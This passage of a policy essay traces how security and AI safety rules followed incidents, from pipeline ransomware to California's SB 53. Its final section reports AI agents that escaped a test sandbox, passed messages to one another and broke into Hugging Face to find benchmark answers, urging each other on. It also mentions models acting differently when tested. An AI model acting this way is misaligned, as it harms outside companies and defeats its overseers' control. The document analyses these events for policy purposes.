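| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | About $420,000 | Protected technical drawings inadequately |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | Lacked required safeguards on two Navy contracts |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | One business unit did not meet a contract's security terms |

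LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, is the most instructive case. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing safeguard, down to a minimum of −203. LOGZONE had given itself 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government auditors scored it at −170 in 2024. No whistleblower was involved, as Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* points out, so the perfect score might have stood without the audit.

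The settlements are a real penalty, and the Honeywell one came after the suspension, so the Pentagon's safeguards are still enforced to some degree. But five settlements in eighteen months is few for an industry of about 200,000 companies. Some of these companies are continuing with outside certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which most respondents already had certification or still planned to get it, though companies that answer an assessor's survey are likely to be keener on certification than others. By late October the department's task force had set out short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

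### Colonial Pipeline

Ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline on 7 May 2021, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern states. On 27 May, twenty days later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued a directive to the roughly one hundred pipeline operators it considered critical. They had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their security with TSA's guidelines within 30 days.

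Those guidelines had been voluntary for about a decade. The first directive would not have stopped the intruders. A second, in July, required specific safeguards, including the multi-factor login that Colonial's old remote-access account had lacked.

The attack almost certainly caused the directives. The 2001 law that created TSA had given it the power to issue emergency security orders without first asking for public comment. GAO criticised TSA's oversight of pipelines in 2018, but TSA still relied on voluntary guidelines until fuel ran short.

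TSA's quick action had drawbacks. Operators complained that the July directive set rigid technical rules, written for office computers, that could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline. In July 2022 TSA replaced it with a version that specified the results operators had to achieve and let them choose how. The directives also expire after a year unless TSA renews them, and the agency did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

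### Drugs and aircraft

Two American laws from before the computer age show the same split between rules that followed a disaster and rules that an industry wanted.

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the flavour but not the toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

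Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933 and finally passed one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The deaths ended the delay and also led drafters to add a requirement, missing from earlier drafts, that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. That rule would very probably have prevented the deaths, since a simple animal test would have revealed the poison. In 1962, by contrast, the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide helped Congress pass a requirement that drugs be shown to work, although ineffectiveness was not thalidomide's main fault. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for changes of that sort before the scandal.

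Aircraft makers and would-be airlines asked for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. They wanted regulation because passengers, investors and insurers were reluctant to trust an unregulated business, and one reckless pilot's crash damaged the whole industry's reputation. A disaster played a small part, though it had nothing to do with unlicensed civilian pilots. After the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm in September 1925, President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation, and it recommended federal support for civil flying.

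### Comparative research on disasters

Birkland compared four kinds of event in *After Disaster*, and the policy response to each depended heavily on which groups were ready to use the event. Engineers and scientists concerned with earthquakes already had proposals for safer buildings, and they got a federal research programme. Hurricanes did as much damage or more, but fewer organised experts had a programme to offer, so Congress concentrated on relief money. Oil spills gave environmental groups pictures that nobody could dispute. After Three Mile Island, supporters and opponents of nuclear power each read the accident as proof of what they already believed.

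His later work on aviation security includes a case that fits poorly with the idea that rules follow from what went wrong. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed new airport security measures within three months. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen et al., 2017) collects case studies of offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several rich democracies. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to reorganised agencies and much tighter standards, so the size of a crisis poorly predicts the response. The book recommends standing expert bodies that investigate crises and propose reforms. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this for computer incidents until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January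 2025, while they were examining Salt Typhoon.

### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in the cases where a rule came quickly: a remedy was ready, people could name an organisation whose lapse let the harm happen, an enforcer already had the authority to act, and few organisations had to change. The judgements in this table are rough and the cases were picked for contrast, so it can only suggest a pattern.

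| Case | Remedy ready | Clear culprit | Authority in place | Few to regulate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Directive in 20 days |
| Personnel office | Yes | Yes | Over agencies only | Yes | Quick changes in government, none for companies |
| Sulfanilamide | Partly | Yes | No | No | Law in about eight months |
| Change Healthcare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rule still unfinished in late 2026 |
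| Chip cards | Yes | No | Yes | No | New liability four years after the announcement |
| Defence contractors | Yes | No | Yes | No | Self-checks after 12 years, outside checks suspended |
| Year 2000 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Repairs finished by the date |
| Air Commerce Act | Partly | No | No | Yes | Law that the industry had sought |

Every case had at least part of a remedy ready, so a ready remedy seems close to a precondition and cannot explain why some cases moved faster than others. A clear culprit, such as Massengill, helps to pass a law, but Visa imposed its requirements without one. Sulfanilamide is the main exception to the pattern, since Congress had to create the authority and the new rule covered a whole industry. Delaying action may be harder after more than a hundred deaths from a single product than after a theft of records.

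The Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline breaches are the most similar pair. In both, ransomware gangs entered a single well-known company through remote access that lacked multi-factor authentication, and a federal agency already had power over that company. But TSA could send an order to about a hundred operators without consulting them, while HHS has to propose a rule, take comments and answer them. The HHS rule would also bind well over a million organisations, including clinics with one doctor.

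## AI safety rules and the argument over warning shots, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union passed rules for the most capable AI models before there had been any AI accident comparable to the poisonings that led to American drug law. The rules mostly require companies to do what the leading ones had already promised. People who consider the rules too weak disagree about whether it will take a disaster to get stronger ones.

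### Five voluntary practices

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By early 2025 most of them had published a safety framework describing the extreme dangers they watch for and how they will respond. These frameworks usually set thresholds. For instance, if a model becomes able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the developer promises stronger safeguards before releasing it.

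Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. They might ask it to plan an attack or break into a practice network. They publish some of the results in a model card or system card, the documentation that comes with a release. Some developers also let outside auditors check their claims.

Incident reporting was the least developed of the five practices. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found no published procedure at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, although Anthropic tends to rank first in such assessments.

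### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and publish what the models could and could not do. Eight more joined in September. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and officials were worried about what its successors might do.

That October, President Biden went further and ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's scale, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the first federal requirement of this kind after about fifteen months. State lawmakers kept the 10^26 threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

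At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores those twelve between 8 and 35 per cent against 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. That is a demanding test for documents that companies had only just begun to write, but a company could score this low and still keep its promise, and nobody could punish it for what it left out.

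### From pledge to law

| Measure | Main duties | Penalty | Enforcer | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Test models and publish their abilities | None | None | ChatGPT and fear of its successors |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Publish a safety framework | None | None | A series of international summits |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Prevent mass harm, keep a shutdown switch, hire yearly auditors | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | Attorney general | Expected future abilities |
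| California SB 53, 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general | The SB 1047 veto and an expert report |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same, with faster reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | Expected future abilities |
| EU AI Act, 2024, and code of practice, 2025 | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure systems | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | ChatGPT, which appeared during the negotiations |

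State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most ambitious of these measures. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, and put duties on the companies that rented out the computers. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

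Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

Newsom's objection to a size threshold was probably not decisive, because exactly a year later he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, that also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 left out the shutdown switch, the compulsory audits and the duties on computing companies, which made it much easier for the industry to accept. Anthropic supported it.

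### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows that approach. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

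The developer decides what goes into its framework but must then follow it, much as regulators held Equifax to its own 48-hour patch rule. The state therefore doesn't have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date. But this approach encourages vague promises, because a company that commits to little is less likely to be found in breach. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

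Amendments repeatedly cut the bill back. The legislative staff analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped mandatory audits, which would have begun in 2030. According to an earlier committee analysis, they had chosen 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

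California's SB 53 made existing voluntary practices compulsory, as Visa's antivirus rule had. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice but that not all of them reported enough. It refers to the academics' report and to testimony about what models could do, but does not mention an accident.

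### SB 53 in practice

The fullest study of how to implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and twelve colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma, since governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The paper highlights three decisions for California: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

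The present definitions may produce very few reports. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Earlier drafts were broader, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that had already caused harm.

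In August 2026 state officials told a hearing that an OpenAI test in which AI agents had broken into another company did not meet the threshold. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The state can fine a developer that hides a reportable incident, but only if someone discovers it.

It is also unclear how many companies the law covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely disclose these figures, so the true number is probably higher.

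### New York, Illinois and Europe

The RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suspect that she also expected less industry resistance to a copy of SB 53.

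The amendments cut the RAISE Act's penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and the attorney general set up a separate enforcement team in November. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither state's law explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

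Illinois went furthest on audits with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York had considered that requirement but dropped it. A CSIS study that runs to June 2026 describes the Illinois bill as recently approved.

The EU's rules cover more models and carry much larger penalties. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it gave little thought to general-purpose models, and negotiators added duties for them after ChatGPT appeared. The strictest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add individual smaller models. A fine of 3 per cent of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026.

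The act describes the duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act. The code requires developers to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. It also requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

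None of these laws needed a disaster to pass. Two conditions that had helped speed up earlier security rules were present, since a remedy was ready and there were only a few companies to regulate. But CSIS also found that the heaviest proposals had failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice had become law. A company that already published a framework could comply with SB 53 at little extra cost. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes a similar point, but adds that the law brings companies that had done less up to the same level. Opponents defeated or weakened the proposals that would have forced leading developers to change their practices, with Illinois the main exception.

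### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that the head of a leading AI company told him privately that governments would regulate AI properly only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive saw such a disaster as the better of two outcomes, the other being an irreversible loss of control. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what most executives think. The belief is also convenient for an executive who could adopt stricter safeguards without waiting for a law.

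Still, the history of SB 1047 gives some support to the idea that a warning shot would lead to regulation. Members of Congress dismissed the bill partly because no such incident had happened yet. Governments can also agree quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September they had adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents.

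In the AI debate, a warning shot is an event that makes extreme risks vivid before an irreversible disaster. Many people who want strict rules hope for one, often reluctantly, while others think this is a mistake.

### Why a warning shot might fail

Researchers who want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence have listed the conditions a warning shot would have to meet to produce a useful response. The table applies those conditions to two events often suggested as warning shots.

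| Test | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on power or water |
|---|---|---|
| Is it likely to happen? | Plausible | Yes, though defenders have AI too |
| Would it come in time? | Perhaps not, because governments would be busy with the emergency | Probably |
| Would people feel its effects? | Yes | Yes, if services stopped for long enough |
| Would it be sudden? | Yes | Perhaps not, if attacks grew gradually worse |
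| Would it be unexpected? | Yes | Probably not, after years of warnings |
| Would people blame AI? | Hard to establish | Fairly likely |
| Would they want less AI development? | Doubtful, since AI might help find a vaccine | Doubtful, since AI also helps defenders |

They add an eighth condition, that somebody must have a workable policy ready. The last row of the table seems the most important. An attack on a water company might lead to better security for water companies and larger budgets for defensive AI, while development of more powerful models continued as before. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the government similarly regulated pipelines but left ransomware gangs' tools much as they were.

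Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) that a disaster teaches people only what they are prepared to see. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds.

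Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only if it is easy to recognise, confirms a danger that people already understand and points to an obvious next step. She therefore advises persuading people now. Her argument resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows, and after SolarWinds, SBOM advocates benefited from having prepared in this way.

A comment beneath Elmore's essay quotes a more basic objection, which the writer Gwern made after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. He argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition it does little damage, so people can see it as either a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. The chatbot's threats were empty, and people turned them into jokes. In his view, each such episode makes the next one seem more normal.

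Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that a smaller AI disaster might happen but doubt that it would teach the right lesson. On the book's website, *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI developers with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew and then flew successful missions. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly why it happened. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to react. A smaller disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could say that a smarter one would have avoided it.

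Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Scientists still argue about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Most of that research was still going on in August 2025. They concede that a government with a plan ready could use a minor disaster to justify a much larger response, as the United States used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq.

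### Acting on perceived danger

Political leaders sometimes act on a danger before it causes the harm they fear. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither used a nuclear weapon. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much the film contributed.

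Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent for AI because leaders knew what the weapons could do. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it, and in 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. There has been no comparable demonstration of what a superintelligent system would do.

A better example may be the US government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability helped lead to CISA's three-day patch deadline. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation. According to CSIS, after Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, the White House's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of an order requiring developers to prove future models safe before release. The June order instead made government testing voluntary. The government also signed testing agreements with three more developers, and on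 12 June it blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos or a related Anthropic model.

A demonstration of ability moved a reluctant government to act, but the government took firm action mainly against foreign users and slow federal agencies. It left American developers free to choose, as the laws that followed ChatGPT had largely done. Perceived danger seems to be enough to produce rules that the regulated companies can accept.

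### Evidence before stronger rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that governments should start with transparency laws such as SB 53. He wrote that if strong evidence of danger emerged, the rules should become correspondingly strong. In principle, a test result or a near miss could provide that evidence without anyone being hurt.

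Amodei does not say in advance what would count as strong evidence, and developers hold most of the evidence. A company that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests has a reason to interpret the result favourably and to publish only part of it. Transparency laws reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they let developers redact trade secrets and security details.

An outside auditor with access to the redacted material could reduce the problem further. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of frontier developers, covering their models, their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private material and examine the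 whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, before long, the second for the leading ones, but think the top two are not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues do not want to wait for a catastrophe, but one of their models came from a scandal. They want a body to supervise AI auditors, like the one Congress created for company auditors in 2002, after auditors failed to stop frauds at Enron and WorldCom. AI auditing would have the same weakness if developers chose and paid their own auditors, so the proposal calls for exploring other ways to pay them. There are also likely to be too few auditors. The Pentagon suspended its outside assessments of contractors partly because of a shortage of assessors, even though they were checking 110 well-understood safeguards.

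### How far the comparison with cybersecurity holds

Computer security requirements grew out of repeated losses. Insurers could see what ransomware was costing them, require multi-factor login at the next renewal, and check a year or two later whether claims had fallen. Most victims recovered, so a company that was wrong about a safeguard could lose money and then try something else.

There is no such record for extreme AI risks. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance of twenty years passing without one, and an insurer would then have no past catastrophes on which to base a premium.

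Judge Hand's formula has the same difficulty. If a set of safety tests costs $20 million and a failure would cost $1 billion, the tests are worth running when they reduce the chance of failure by more than 2 percentage points. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.002 percentage points, and nobody can measure a probability that precisely for an event that has never happened. The formula is not useful for human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a lawsuit.

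Remedies are also less certain in AI safety than in computer security. Installing the patch would have stopped WannaCry, but retraining a model may hide a fault instead of removing it. A dangerous-capability test can show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but a pass does not prove that the model is safe, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. A developer may also see that its model has got out of control without learning whether anyone was hurt, which determines whether it must report the incident under SB 53.

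The difference between security losses and AI harms is easy to overstate. Some security losses were hard to trace or slow to repair. Intruders were inside SolarWinds for more than a year, and scanners missed Heartbleed. Many AI harms are common and recoverable. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, somebody can usually identify the product, estimate the damage and demand a fix. Courts, insurers and buyers could probably handle these cases much as they handled card fraud.

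The main disagreement is over whether handling such everyday failures would prepare anyone for the extreme ones. Singer and his colleagues, like Amodei, expect evidence from early incidents to improve later rules. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system would be a different kind of problem and would allow no second attempt. If they are right, even a very good record of small incidents could be misleading, because safeguards that contained weaker systems might fail all at once against a stronger one.

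Reporting near misses would help in either case. Pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and most of those reports concern flights on which nobody was hurt. SB 53's definitions of reportable incidents leave out most of the AI equivalents. California's emergency services office must begin sending lawmakers an anonymized yearly summary of incidents on 1 January 2027, and under these definitions the first summary may contain almost none.

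## AI agents break into outside systems, and governments respond, July to December 2026

SB 53's definitions mostly leave out break-ins like those disclosed from July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that can take many actions, such as running programs, without a person directing each one. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

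### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. It ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a set of computers sealed off from the internet. They escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

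OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were meant to work separately but had found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version did not check that, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

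The damage was small compared with the card thefts and ransomware attacks that shaped earlier rules. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, one database and some stores of source code. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI's customer data were not affected.

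Hugging Face found that no altered software had reached its users. Other companies download and run what it hosts, much as SolarWinds' customers installed Orion, so an intruder trying to spread altered software could have done far more harm with the same access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet from the sandbox |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity causes an outage |
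| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected server, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's first statement said that its own security team had discovered the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said the company did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Both accounts fit the August timeline. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise an alert, but three days after Hugging Face's public notice and nearly eight weeks after a team inside OpenAI had seen agents on the internet. The leaders who handled the July incident either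 had not heard about that earlier sighting or had not understood what it meant.

### Anthropic and other disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its agents had got out of tests and into outside systems. It had searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs, so the rate was about one case per 47,000 runs. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which seems likely to have prompted it.

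Developers run tests in enormous numbers. At a rate of one in 47,000, a company that ran a million tests would expect about 21 such cases. The rate also gives little indication of how bad the worst case might be, and it counts only cases the search could recognise. Further disclosures concerned Meta, Google and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

### Whether careless testing was to blame

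Some critics blamed careless test set-ups more than the models, and OpenAI's own account contains plenty of evidence for that view. The company switched off safeguards on purpose, relied on a sandbox that was not completely sealed, and restarted its hacking tests within days of an incident it had not fully understood. Dubach similarly argues that the failure involved a whole system, including the permissions, network connections and monitoring around the model.

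The set-up can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly tried to cheat by probing the computers around them, and that the training had reinforced this. In the reasoning that such models write out as they work, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as arguably unauthorised, then returned to its goal of finding a solution. When another agent paused over the same problem, a third told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

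This disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If the set-up was at fault, a stronger sandbox fixes most of the problem, as timely patching would have at Equifax. If the model was also at fault, a stronger sandbox protects Hugging Face but doesn't change how the model tends to behave, and its developer may later want to connect it to the internet to make it more useful to customers. OpenAI accepted both explanations and promised more isolated sandboxes, closer monitoring, and stricter checks on models' behaviour throughout training.

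OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, applies here too, because someone who blames the sandbox can accept every fact in OpenAI's account without becoming more worried about AI. Still, it is unusual for the company responsible to draw the alarming conclusion itself.

### Bills and drafts, July to October

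On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch bill. Rep. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the incident, and supporters described it as a basic safety mechanism for agents that act independently. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would also have required a shutdown switch. Such a requirement fits the incident poorly. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of its security alert, so it could evidently turn its agents off, but it had taken more than a week to notice what they were doing.

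The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. The break-in cannot have been the source of this bill. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) is in a file dated 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward and only five days after Hugging Face's first notice, and it already defines tiers of developer by their spending over the previous 36 months.

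By mid-September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws.

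A duty of care would let the commerce secretary ask why a developer lacked a precaution that a more careful competitor already took, even if the secretary had written no rule requiring it. Judge Hand asked the same question about the tugboats. This approach would suit a field that changes quickly, but developers would be unsure what was enough until the secretary or a court had decided a few cases.

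Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to oppose the proposal to override state laws. They argued that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts showed the need for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Campaigners had wanted most of these measures for years before the incidents.

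The companies also wanted to influence the rules. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, and Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can easily follow, as Anthropic could with SB 53.

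Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii thought Congress should act before something "horrifying" happened, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). By contrast, Stuart Russell said an AI executive believed governments would need a disaster like Chernobyl before they acted.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House moved faster than Congress by asking companies for promises. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which has an AI division. The companies promised internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, but the accord gave no dates. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

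On 4 October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its leaders. Its first action followed another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The visa case seems to have done less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it directly involved a government department, which may explain why officials acted so soon.

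The force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the timetable, which would run out around mid-February 2027.

On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

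| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January |
| Aim for a meeting of independent directors on whether it has complied | 31 January |

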